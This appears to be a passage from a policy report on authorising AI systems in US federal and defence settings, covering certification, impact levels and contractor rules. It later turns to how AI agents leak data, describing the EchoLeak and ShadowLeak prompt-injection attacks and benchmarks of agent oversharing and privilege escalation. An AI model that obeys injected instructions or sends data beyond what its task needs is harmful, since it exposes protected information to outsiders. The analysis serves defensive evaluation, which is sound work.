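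By November 2026 several AI products had 20x certifications, but most were pilot certifications, which providers had earned before the Consolidated Rules came out. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that ChatGPT had a pilot Class C certification and Google's Gemini for Government a pilot Class B. Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, had just received the first full Class C certification. Nearly 100 products, including one from Anthropic, had started the process. There were seven Class A certifications, but no full Class B certifications and no 20x Class D certifications, pilot or full.

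FedRAMP has labelled pilot certifications on the Marketplace since 21 October 2026. The label means that the provider earned the certification under earlier requirements, not that the product is less secure. FedRAMP designed the first pilot mainly to prove that automated checks could work, and examined the indicators in more depth in the second. An official considering ChatGPT or Gemini should therefore ask which requirements the latest assessment covered and when the provider will move to the full rules.

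An agency that wants Class D assurance for an AI system currently has to use a Rev5 service. The agent in the earlier example, which became a High system when an administrator connected it to investigative files, would probably need that assurance.

### When the model changes

AI companies often update their services. FedRAMP used to require 30 days' notice before any significant change, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) instead bases the notice required on the type of change.

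| Type of change | Example for an AI service | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary code fixes or more computing capacity | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | A new model in an approved AI service, with no exposure of federal data to new services | Notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | A new AI feature that affects federal data differently, for example by training on it or sending it to a new outside service | Send initial plans 30 business days ahead and final plans 10 business days ahead, then report after the change and after checking it |
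| Change of class | A move from Class B to Class C | Apply again and obtain a new assessment |

The provider decides which type applies, but it must explain the choice in its notice and keep records that FedRAMP can request. For a transformative change, FedRAMP recommends but does not require a review by an outside assessor when the security decisions need human judgement. In an emergency, a provider can make any significant change first and send the paperwork afterwards.

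Kelley (2026) reported on 4 August, in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, that agencies could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise. One of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack a few weeks earlier. ChatGPT has a pilot certification, and the pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* let providers make most significant changes without advance government approval. Authorising officials are expected to account for the risk of such changes when they first approve a service.

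If GPT-5.6 ran within the existing service and did not send federal data to any new outside service, it would match FedRAMP's example of an adaptive change. Under the 2026 rules, agencies might then not learn of it until two working weeks after their employees started using it. Treating the new model as an adaptive change makes sense if the main concern is where the data goes, because the same servers, accounts and logs may still protect that data.

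A new model can behave very differently from the one it replaces, even if it fills the same role in the service. It may be better at finding files, more likely to act without approval, or easier for an outsider to manipulate. FedRAMP's general tests partly cover this problem, since a change that alters the service's "risk profile" counts as transformative. A provider could reasonably classify a switch to a much more capable model as transformative or not, depending on whether it followed the general test or the specific example.

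Agent features are more often transformative changes. If a certified chatbot gains a tool that sends email, or a browser run by another company, federal data can travel along a new route, so agencies should receive notice before the change. A new model that uses existing tools is harder to classify. If an agent already has permission to send email, replacing its model adds no new connection, but the agency's earlier tests may no longer predict what the agent will send.

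FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) defends the programme's approach as a way to give government the latest capabilities "without undue delay". Delay can also harm security, because a newer model may resist attacks better than the one it replaces. But giving a few days' advance notice would be a small burden on providers, especially if the old model stayed available while agencies ran their tests. Until FedRAMP requires such notice for new models, an authorising official can require, as a condition of use, that administrators turn on a new model only after testing, provided the service lets them control which models employees can use.

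### How much a certification shows

The new process is faster. FedRAMP completed 144 authorisations in fiscal 2025 and cleared its backlog. Continuous measurement also improves on a yearly document review, because a provider's automated check can find an open network port months before an assessor would. In its review of the second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) observed that trends in the measurement data increased users' confidence in a provider's security programme.

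The evidence still comes largely from the provider, which selects the safeguards, writes the automated checks and hires the assessor. The assessor may also advise the provider, as long as this does not compromise the assessment. A check can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a program might report every day that all known databases are encrypted while missing a new one that holds AI logs. Independent assessors are supposed to catch such gaps, but those in the second pilot were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover. FedRAMP acknowledged that they needed more guidance.

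FedRAMP's own capacity is another limit. According to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, the programme received 26 complete packages in the first pilot but finished reviewing only 13 in that phase, because of unexpected demand and then the shutdown. When the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, announced the AI priority track, it warned that the focus on new authorisations would affect the timing of FedRAMP's other projects. FedRAMP now hopes to certify thousands of services. Automation can reduce the work on each package, but people still have to judge whether the checks are meaningful and follow up when a certified service gets worse.

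The most important gap for AI systems is that none of the process's 46 indicators mentions AI or requires a test of whether a model follows hostile instructions, reveals data to the wrong user or misuses a tool. Several are still useful. Tight permissions limit what a manipulated agent can reach, and restrictions on network traffic limit where it can send data. Some indicators also map to a control on input validation, which normally means checking that input has an acceptable form and content. A conventional check is unlikely to stop a prompt injection, because the injection is ordinary, well-formed text.

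Other FedRAMP rules could partly fill the gap. Yearly Rev5 assessments for Classes C and D cover red-team exercises, in which testers imitate attackers and could try prompt injection. The new vulnerability rules call on providers to look for all potential weaknesses, and a careful provider could take that to include a model that outsiders can manipulate. But both depend on the provider or assessor choosing to check for these problems. FedRAMP could require providers of AI services to run a standard set of behavioural tests whenever they change the model and to publish the results in the certification package. Each agency would then not need to request the results separately.

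A current Class C certification is therefore good evidence that a provider has basic cloud security and that an outsider has checked it, but weak evidence that an agent built on the service will keep an agency's data in the right place, even if every safeguard in the package works as described. Whether the agent does so depends heavily on the agency's own settings and tests. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* states that oversight and enforcement belong to OMB, the Government Accountability Office and agencies' inspectors general, not to the programme. In March 2026 the inspectors general reported many cases in which agencies had not met their responsibilities when using cloud services.

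## Authorising AI on defence networks

The Defense Department builds on FedRAMP's assessments but adds its own steps. To use an AI system, the office in charge of a programme first chooses an impact level and a cloud service with a provisional authorisation at that level. It then obtains an authorisation to operate (ATO) for its own use of the service, and permission to connect the service to the network. DISA, the agency that runs much of this process, calls this office the "mission owner".

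### Choosing the impact level

The mission owner rates confidentiality, integrity and availability under CNSSI 1253, which keeps the three ratings separate. Civilian agencies rate the same three properties under a different standard and use the highest as the overall rating. DISA bases IL2 and IL4 on moderate confidentiality and integrity, and IL5 and IL6 on high ratings for both. DISA leaves availability largely to the contract, so a command that needs an AI agent to keep working through a crisis has to negotiate that with the provider.

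The table shows what each level requires of a cloud provider. Tiers are grades of federal background investigation, from Tier 1 for low-risk jobs to Tier 5 for the most sensitive.

| | IL2 | IL4 | IL5 | IL6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can share the hardware | Any customer | Government customers and their suppliers, and sometimes other companies, with strong virtual separation | Federal customers only | Federal customers' Secret systems only |
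| Location | US jurisdiction | US jurisdiction | US jurisdiction | US facilities approved for classified information |
| Provider staff with access | Any nationality | US citizens, nationals or other "U.S. persons" | US citizens, nationals or other "U.S. persons" | US citizens |
| Minimum investigation | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 2, or Tier 4 for access to customer data | Tier 3, or Tier 5 for posts with government-wide impact |

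Virtual separation means software keeps customers apart on shared machines. IL5 requires physical separation from customers outside the federal government, although DISA was reviewing that rule when it published its guide in January 2025. The rule raises costs for AI companies, because large models run on expensive chips that a company would normally share among all its customers. IL6 also requires a closed environment for processing, storage and administration. If a model malfunctions there, the company's engineers cannot log in from their usual workstations to fix it.

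A mission owner may choose a higher impact level than the data requires, such as IL6 for an agent that could combine unclassified records into a Secret answer.

DISA's scale stops at Secret, so the semi-official "IL7" has no column. For anything higher, DISA points to approved cloud services from the intelligence community. A buyer can check an IL5 claim against published rules on hardware, staff and location, but outsiders have no comparable rules for checking an IL7 claim.

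### The provisional authorisation

For IL2, a FedRAMP certification at the old Moderate or High level counts automatically. For IL4 and above, part of the Defense Department has to sponsor the service. An independent assessor checks the service against FedRAMP's requirements and the additional defence controls together. DISA's staff then review the assessor's report, and a DISA official decides whether to sign the provisional authorisation. DISA wrote these rules before FedRAMP announced its 20x route, so they do not cover 20x certifications.

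Two of the questions DISA considers beyond the standard controls matter particularly for AI. The service must keep working if the department restricts or cuts internet access during a conflict or attack. An assistant that sends each question to an outside search company would lose its search feature, and one that depends on an outside model would stop working. DISA also examines whether the provider's own internet connection could become a back door into NIPRNet.

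The provider must disclose any other cloud services it relies on. If one of these lacks a provisional authorisation, DISA assesses it as part of the main service. If one later loses its authorisation, the main service may lose its own. The provider must also give six months' notice of a possible change of ownership, which could be awkward for an AI start-up negotiating a quick sale.

A provisional authorisation can depend on how the customer sets up the service. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* says that customers at IL5 must use Assured Workloads and buy one of two support plans. It lists Google Workspace, the company's email and document suite, at IL4. An agent running on Google Cloud at IL5 could therefore put data in the wrong place by saving a report to a Workspace folder, even though both services belong to the same approved company.

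Defence procurement rules generally require the provisional authorisation before the department awards a contract. The department's chief information officer can waive this, and a private version that runs in government facilities can obtain its authorisation later, before anyone uses it for real work. At IL6, however, a company new to classified work has to sign the contract before it can get the authorisation, because its facilities need a security clearance, which it can get only if it has a contract that involves classified work.

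DISA prohibits providers from using the department's data for any purpose that the contract does not specify. This partly addresses employees' worry that their prompts to the department's chatbots might help train commercial models. The protection depends on the contract's wording, so the mission owner should check what it allows the provider to do with prompts, outputs and user feedback.

### The mission owner's approval and the connection

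The provisional authorisation covers the provider's service, while the mission owner's ATO covers what the mission owner adds or controls. For a finished software product, that includes user accounts, settings and rules for use. For an AI agent, it should also include the connectors, the permissions behind them and the instructions that staff write for the agent. The mission owner's authorising official must review DISA's evidence and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for this use. If the risk isn't acceptable, the mission owner can add safeguards, or ask the provider to add them and put the provider's promises in the contract.

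DISA expects the mission owner to have sole control of the encryption keys for its stored data, so that the provider's staff cannot easily read the data. This can protect an agent's stored logs and search index, but it doesn't protect text during processing, because ordinary AI models can only work on decrypted text.

A service that DISA has assessed still needs separate approval to connect to NIPRNet. The mission owner registers the service for connection approval, lists the network ports and protocols it will use, adds it to the department's list of permitted traffic, and names a certified cybersecurity team to watch for attacks. At IL4 and IL5, traffic between NIPRNet and an outside provider's cloud normally passes through a cloud access point, a gateway that lets the department monitor or cut the connection.

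These checks can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved server, but they are less useful against an agent that sends the wrong file through an approved email service, because that transfer looks like normal traffic at the gateway.

### The Risk Management Framework and its successor

A system gets its ATO through the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which the department adapted from NIST's version. The mission owner prepares, categorises the system, selects security controls and puts them in place. An assessor tests the controls, the authorising official decides whether to accept the risk, and the mission owner then monitors the system. An ATO typically lasts up to three years, during which an AI company may replace its model many times.

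In September 2025 the department announced a successor to the RMF, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, and criticised the RMF for relying too much on static checklists and manual work. The new construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboarding and operations. It calls for automated checks, constant monitoring and more reuse of existing approvals. The announcement set out principles but did not itself replace the detailed instruction behind the RMF, on which DISA's January 2025 cloud guides are based. Anyone reviewing an AI system's approval should therefore check which process officials followed.

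Continuous authorisation began before the construct. Since February 2022 the department has let some software teams release new versions without seeking a new ATO each time. The team must continuously monitor its security controls, be able to actively defend the system against attacks, and use an approved method of building software securely. The official can withdraw this permission if the team's security gets worse.

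Continuous authorisation suits AI systems in one respect, because a three-year-old assessment is of little use if the company has since replaced the model. But standard monitoring checks for problems such as missing software patches and unusual log-ins, so a team with continuous authorisation for an agent would need to add behavioural tests and run them before each change of model.

### When one component rejects another's approval

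The Army, the Air Force and the department's other components have their own authorising officials. Department policy favours reciprocity, in which components reuse each other's tests and approvals, and in May 2024 the deputy defense secretary told them to do so unless the risk was too great. Under DISA's rules, officials must use the provisional authorisation as a foundation for their own decision, but they do not have to approve the system. A component's own ATO does not extend to the others, but a service that the department's chief information officer and DISA designate for the whole department can receive an enterprise ATO, which every component may rely on.

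The experimental chatbot NIPRGPT shows the limits of reciprocity. The Air Force released it on the unclassified network in June 2024, and about 700,000 people across the department used it, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from SOAA, a special operations association. The Army blocked it in April 2025 over concerns about "cybersecurity and data governance", while Air Force staff could still use it. The department shut NIPRGPT down on 31 December 2025, three weeks after launching GenAI.mil.

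The Army's own tool, CamoGPT, also runs on SIPRNet, where it can process Secret information but cannot reach the web. As of January 2026, the department planned to keep it. Like Claude, CamoGPT was in use on a classified network before the high-profile agreements of May 2026.

A component's right to refuse another component's authorisation is clearly valuable, because its own official answers for the risk and may know of data or connections that the first official did not consider. But it also means that several teams may repeat the same tests while their users wait. Sharing the full test results would help more than sharing only the signed approval, since the second official could then test only what differs in the new setting.

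### GenAI.mil and its agents

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with only Google's Gemini, at IL5. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, recounts from earlier reporting that a pop-up appeared on employees' screens with the words "I want YOU to use AI" and a link. A senior Army official and others in the official's office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers.

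Opinions differed on whether GenAI.mil improved security. Emilia Probasco, a former Pentagon official, thought it probably did, because some employees had probably been using AI on their home computers. A defence official countered that older tools, including CamoGPT, had "more security and applications" (SOAA reports both views). Both could be right, since GenAI.mil may be safer than a public chatbot but offer weaker protection than a specialised military tool.

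On 10 March 2026, Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, announced that Google would provide Gemini agents, starting on unclassified networks because most users are there. He also expected to bring agents to classified and Top Secret work, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). SOAA reports that personnel had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by late April.

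That number does not show how many agents were in regular use or could do anything risky. Some may do little more than answer questions about a few files. But no authorising official could examine 100,000 agents individually, so security depends heavily on the limits the platform sets for all of them, such as which connectors employees can add and whether an agent can send anything without a person's approval.

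ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform on 31 August 2026, also at IL5. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), officials had promised in December, almost nine months earlier, that other models would soon follow. The department's ChatGPT started with chat, files, projects and custom versions that users can set up for particular tasks, with more features to come. It keeps data inside its own environment and does not use it to train OpenAI's models, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Grok's features include persistent projects and "reusable playbooks" that store an office's working knowledge (Lopez). Such features save time, but they could pass one person's CUI to colleagues who should not have it, unless the software checks each user's access.

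### Agreements for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI at IL6 and IL7. They were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Anthropic was not among them because of a dispute over how the military could use its models.

A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies had contracts while others were still settling the details, so the announcement did not mean that eight new AI systems were running on Secret networks. Under the rule on facility clearances, a company without a contract would not be able to get a provisional authorisation at IL6 unless it already had cleared facilities from other work. A model developer can avoid some of the delay by using another company's cleared cloud, although its own application would still need approval.

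The department also wants to extend GenAI.mil itself to IL6 and IL7. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in its AI office, is quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* as expecting more models "within the next few months", but he did not give a date for the classified versions. The table separates what the department had announced from what people could use.

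| System | Network or level | Announced | Available to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT | NIPRNet | June 2024 | June 2024 to December 2025 |
| CamoGPT | Includes SIPRNet | Before GenAI.mil | In use as of January 2026 |
| Gemini on GenAI.mil | IL5 | December 2025 | 9 December 2025 |
| Gemini agents | Unclassified networks | 10 March 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | IL5 | December 2025 | 31 August 2026 |
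| Eight companies' AI | IL6 and "IL7" | 1 May 2026 | No date in the announcement |

The best evidence that a model is running at a given level is a named service with a provisional authorisation and a mission owner whose staff can log in. For classified systems, much of that evidence may be secret. When it is, outsiders should treat an agreement as evidence only that deployment is planned. Officials with clearances should ask to see the authorisation documents.

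### The Army's warning about its command system

In September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer and an authorising official, wrote an internal memo that shows what can go wrong inside an approved network. It concerned a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, a system that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared data. Anduril was building the prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft.

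Chiulli wrote that the Army could not "control who sees what" on the prototype, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Reuters reported on the memo in October 2025 and said any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance or need to know. The system also lacked logs that would have shown misuse. It hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed, one of which had 25 serious flaws in its code. Chiulli recommended treating the prototype as "very high risk".

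The Army said it had since mitigated the problems, and its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of the normal process of finding and fixing weaknesses. Anduril called the findings an outdated snapshot, and Palantir denied that its platform had any vulnerabilities. The Army's defence is reasonable, since a prototype is the right place to find such faults and an authorising official found them. But the public replies did not include test results, so outsiders could not confirm that users now saw only what they should.

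The same weaknesses would be worse with an AI agent. A soldier with too much access might never open most of the files, but an agent using that soldier's account could search all of them in minutes. Without logs, investigators could not tell which ones it had read. Certifying the underlying cloud would not fix this, because the faults Chiulli described were in the applications and access rules that the Army and its contractors had added.

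### Rules for contractors

Defence contractors hold large amounts of CUI on their own networks, which the department does not authorise. A contractor that runs a system on the department's behalf must follow the impact-level rules. For a contractor's internal systems, the main obligations come from a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012.

The clause requires contractors to protect CUI under NIST SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for organisations outside government. The department uses the second revision, which has 110 requirements, even though NIST has published a third. One requires contractors to control the flow of CUI according to approved authorisations. An AI agent that emails a protected drawing to the wrong supplier would breach this requirement, although NIST wrote it without AI agents in mind.

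If the contractor puts CUI in an outside cloud service, the service must meet requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate baseline, now Class C, and support the clause's rules on incidents, including reporting within 72 hours. A service without FedRAMP approval can qualify if an independent assessor finds that it meets every baseline requirement. The cloud rule covers AI assistants as well as file storage, so an engineer who pastes a protected drawing into an ordinary public chatbot would probably put the company in breach. If the company instead ran an open-weight model on its own servers, the cloud rule would not apply, but the servers would have to meet the 110 requirements.

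The department uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme to check that contractors do this. The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relies mainly on self-assessment. The second phase would have required outside assessments for many contractors from 10 November 2026, but the department suspended it on 13 July. The suspension also covers the third and fourth phases, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements Launches 60 Day Review* (2026).

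Contractors with only basic contract information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Those with controlled unclassified information (CUI) assess themselves against all 110 requirements every three years and confirm their compliance annually. The Defense Department lets contractors with CUI leave some requirements unmet for up to 180 days if they have a plan to meet them. It also carries out some assessments itself.

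Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, justified the pause by citing "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses (Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause (SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). Many of the respondents were contractors who would have had to pay for the assessments. Davies also wanted the programme to rely less on checks at a single point in time, which would suit AI services that change every few weeks.

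The Cyber AB, the body that accredits CMMC assessors, replied that there is "absolutely no substitute" for outside verification and that self-assessment had already failed in the defence industry. It has an interest in the outcome, but its argument is sound for AI tools. A small supplier may not know that a software update has added an AI assistant to its email, and an outside assessor is more likely to notice.

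A contractor that misreports its compliance in a self-assessment can still face a case under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* suggests that the suspension may increase this risk, because the contractor's own statement is now the main check. The threat of legal action discourages lying, but it does less to help an honest company that has misunderstood where its AI tools send data.

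*RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 27 October 2026) reports that the department's task force has since outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems. Until the department changes the rules, an official who shares CUI with a contractor should ask which AI services the contractor uses and whether anyone outside the company has checked them.

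## How an agent can carry data to the wrong place

An authorising official needs a threat assessment of the agent itself before signing, because neither a cloud certification nor an authorisation to operate establishes where the agent will send the data it reads. The assessment should list everything the agent can read, every place it can send or save text, who can see each of those places, and who can put text in front of the agent. The assessors then ask how information could pass from each source to each destination.

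The supply officer's agent, which finds out why a delivery is late, might be able to read the officer's mailbox, a supply database and a document library. It might also be able to search the web, send email, save files and call a shipping company's tracking tool. These three sources and four destinations make twelve pairings. The agent needs some of them to do its job, such as database to email. Others, such as mailbox to web search, are of little use, and the agency could block them before anyone uses the agent. Data can also go to logs, memory and other agents, which are easy to miss because they aren't on the list of tools.

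### The routes data can take

A web search sends text out as well as bringing text in. If the supply agent searches for a repair manual, then the weather at a foreign port, then that country's customs rules, anyone who sees all three queries can guess what equipment is going where, even though each query looks harmless on its own.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 1,001 multi-part questions, most of which required an agent to alternate between a company's private files and the web. A second AI model tried to infer private facts from the search queries alone. In one example, the agent searches for a company's growth in online traffic in 2020 and then for something else that involves the figure 15%, so an observer can infer that traffic grew by 15%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, leaked private information in 34.0% of runs. Telling it to avoid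 searches that could reveal private information lowered this to 25.5%, mainly because it searched less.

These rates probably overstate the everyday risk, because the questions made leaks likely and the observer saw every query. But a foreign intelligence service may be better at inference than the observer model in the main test. When Gurung and colleagues repeated the evaluation on 100 questions with a stronger observer, Claude Opus 4.7, measured leakage was 52.0%, compared with 38.3% for the original observer.

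Email and shared files are more familiar routes. An agent can choose too broad a distribution list, attach a whole thread when one message would do, or save a report in a folder that the entire command can open. Instructions to check before sharing are weak protection. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to verify identity and consent before answering a request for private information. In one test, the requester invited the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. The agent wrote the private details there without running the checks, because the model had not treated the invitation as a request for information. Three approaches of this kind, none of which used prompt injection, obtained between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items. Earlier attacks on the same defence had obtained 1.9% to 3.0%.

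Some systems divide a task among several agents, which pass messages to one another. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario included 29 sensitive fields, such as diagnoses or account numbers, but the task needed only three. A run counted as a leak if any unneeded field appeared in the place being examined. Each scenario ran once with a single agent and once with two, giving 4,979 paired runs.

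| Where an unneeded field appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, two agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between two agents | 68.8% |
| Any of these places, two agents | 68.9% |

Using two agents reduced leakage in the final answer but increased total leakage. In 41.7% of all runs, the messages or memory contained a leak but the final answer did not. A check of final answers alone would have missed these runs, which made up about 60% of the runs that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues mistakenly give 41.7% as the share of violations that such a check would miss.

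The models in this test date from 2024, and their results varied widely. Messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. Most of these leaks were oversharing that no outsider saw. An unnecessary field in a message may do no harm if both agents serve the same officer, but it could breach the need-to-know rule if one of them serves another office.

Every run that leaked data into memory also leaked data elsewhere, so including memory did not increase the number of leaking runs. But data leaked into memory can remain after the task ends and reach a different user.

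When an agent calls a tool that an outside company runs, the company receives whatever the agent puts in the call. A parcel-tracking tool needs only a parcel number, but an agent might also send the unit's name and the reason the part is urgent. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, El Yagoubi and colleagues found unneeded sensitive data in tool calls in 62% to 86% of cases.

Logs leaked data even more often than tool calls did (85% versus 74% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), because they also recorded the model's intermediate reasoning. Many products also send telemetry (automatic data about usage and faults) to their maker or a monitoring company. An assessor should find out whether the telemetry includes prompts or excerpts from documents.

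### What a separate network prevents

Data can reach someone outside the government, users of a lower-classification network, or colleagues on the same network who have no need to know. Physical separation affects these three kinds of leak very differently.

| Who receives the data | Example | Protection from a physically separate network |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider | An agent puts sensitive text in a web search | Strong, because the agent has no direct route to the internet |
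| Users of a lower network | An agent puts a Secret detail in a report marked unclassified, and an employee transfers the report to NIPRNet | Partial, because approved transfers still cross the gap |
| Colleagues without a need to know | An agent saves an investigator's notes in a library that the whole command can read | None |

On SIPRNet, an agent cannot query a public search engine or call a tool on a company's ordinary servers, and strangers cannot email it instructions. Hostile text can still come from an imported document or an insider, but the attacker then needs another way to get the data out.

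Memory, internal logs and messages between agents are inside the network, so separating networks does not stop leaks through these channels. An agent on NIPRNet can leak data to outsiders as well as colleagues, and it can spread a Secret detail that someone transferred there by mistake.

### Mistakes, prompt injection and oversharing by users

A misdirected email can result from an agent's mistake, an outsider's prompt injection or a user who gave the agent too much. Each cause needs a different remedy.

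An agent asked to tell one unit about a delay might attach a thread that includes other units' orders. A filter for hostile text would miss this mistake because the thread contains none. The remedies are to give the agent less data, test it on ordinary work and check what it sends. These mistakes may be more common than the focus on attackers suggests. In tests by El Yagoubi and colleagues, messages between agents leaked data in 69.3% of runs with no attacker, 70.6% with a weak attack and 66.3% with a strong one, so attacks explain little of the leakage between agents in that study.

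Making an agent more accurate on ordinary tasks does not solve prompt injection, because the agent may also carry out the outsider's instructions competently. The agency has to limit what the agent can do once it has read untrusted text. A filter that looks for hidden instructions helps but would not catch the shared-document approach, which used an ordinary invitation.

A user might upload a whole personnel file to ask about one date, or connect a private mailbox to an agent that colleagues share. The agent can then work as its designers intended and still expose the data. A better model is little help, because the data may reach the wrong system before the model processes it. User training, upload limits and settings that stop employees from adding connectors themselves help more.

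### The confused deputy

In the confused deputy problem, someone who lacks the rights to do something gets a program with those rights to do it for them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone app that has no permission to see the phone's location but gets the location through the system settings app, which does have permission.

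An AI office assistant can easily become a confused deputy. Suppose an agency runs one under a service account that can read every file in a department. An employee who cannot open the inspector general's case files asks for a summary of complaints about a manager. The assistant finds and summarises the case files. The employee has not broken into anything, and the file system's log shows only a permitted read by the service account.

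The same problem can arise between agents when one with little access sends instructions to one with more. The second agent may follow them without checking on whose behalf they were sent.

Ji and colleagues treat any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request as privilege escalation. They list five sources of it: the user's own prompt, tool results, retrieved documents, messages from other agents, and unverified third-party agents. The list is useful for identifying who can influence an agent, but the definition is harder to apply to a live system because nobody has a list of the minimum actions for every request. They also assume that agents overstep only when hostile input prompts them to, but El Yagoubi and colleagues measured high leakage with no attacker.

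Running the assistant under each employee's own permissions would stop the employee from reading the case files, but an outsider whose instructions reach the assistant through an email could still exploit the employee's access.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that searches a user's email and files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe it as the first known case in which prompt injection could extract data from an AI product in commercial use.

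The attacker only had to send an employee an email that looked like normal business and contained instructions for Copilot. The employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal files and follow the email's instructions. Copilot then put sensitive details in its answer in a form that made the employee's software send them to the attacker automatically. The attack got past a prompt-injection filter, a filter on outgoing links and a restriction on which sites the software could contact, each of which stopped simpler versions.

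The security company Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. EchoLeak was demonstrated as a way to steal data, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both ratings reflect an attack that needed no account on the victim's system and no action by the victim.

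Reddy and Gujral link the steps of the attack to existing controls in NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue used in FedRAMP's Rev5 route, including least privilege and information-flow enforcement. So the government's rules already called for the right kinds of safeguard. But an assessor who confirmed only that Copilot had filters and a list of permitted sites would have missed the flaw, because it depended on how the parts worked together.

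ShadowLeak, a related flaw, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email could make the agent find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker. The researchers who found the flaw succeeded in every repeated test. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the data left from the provider's servers, so the customer's browser and device logs might contain no trace of the transfer. An agency that relies on its own monitoring should check whether the provider will supply logs of what the agent sends.

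Both attacks needed a way for an outsider's text to get in and a way for data to get out, and NIPRNet can offer both.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than those of early 2026. The table shows how often attacks on two Claude models succeeded, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results that Anthropic published in April 2026.

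| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a computer, one attempt | 17.8% | 0.43% |
| Using a web browser, no added safeguards | 80.41% | 0.68% |
| Using a web browser, with safeguards | 7.43% | 0% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, by September, the model was the company's most robust yet on an external test of prompt injection through outside content.

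An attack's success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a computer through its graphical interface, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Results also depend heavily on the test. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) attacked unprotected GPT-4o-mini on two standard benchmarks and succeeded 31% of the time on one and 92% on the other.

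Repeated attempts are a serious concern for government, because a foreign intelligence service can send thousands of emails. If each attempt against Mythos Preview had an independent 0.43% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 58% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because attacks on some tasks never succeed. For Opus 4.6, the same calculation overestimates the success rate, giving almost 100% when the measured rate was 78.6%. But an attacker who learns from failures could do better than one who tries at random, and a single success may expose a whole mailbox.

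OpenAI's models have also improved. Shim and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a model from four months earlier. However, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 was better at resisting instructions typed into the chat by a user than instructions that arrived through tools and outside content. Outside content matters more for an agency because strangers can email its employees but usually cannot log in to its chatbot.

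None of these figures can be carried over to Google's Gemini agents on GenAI.mil, or to a Claude agent with different tools. An official should ask the vendor for the attack success rate for the exact model, in a similar setting, after many attempts, with and without safeguards. Even a rate of zero in injection tests would not show that the agent is reliable in other settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same caution about its alignment tests, where an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

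### Task scores and disclosure

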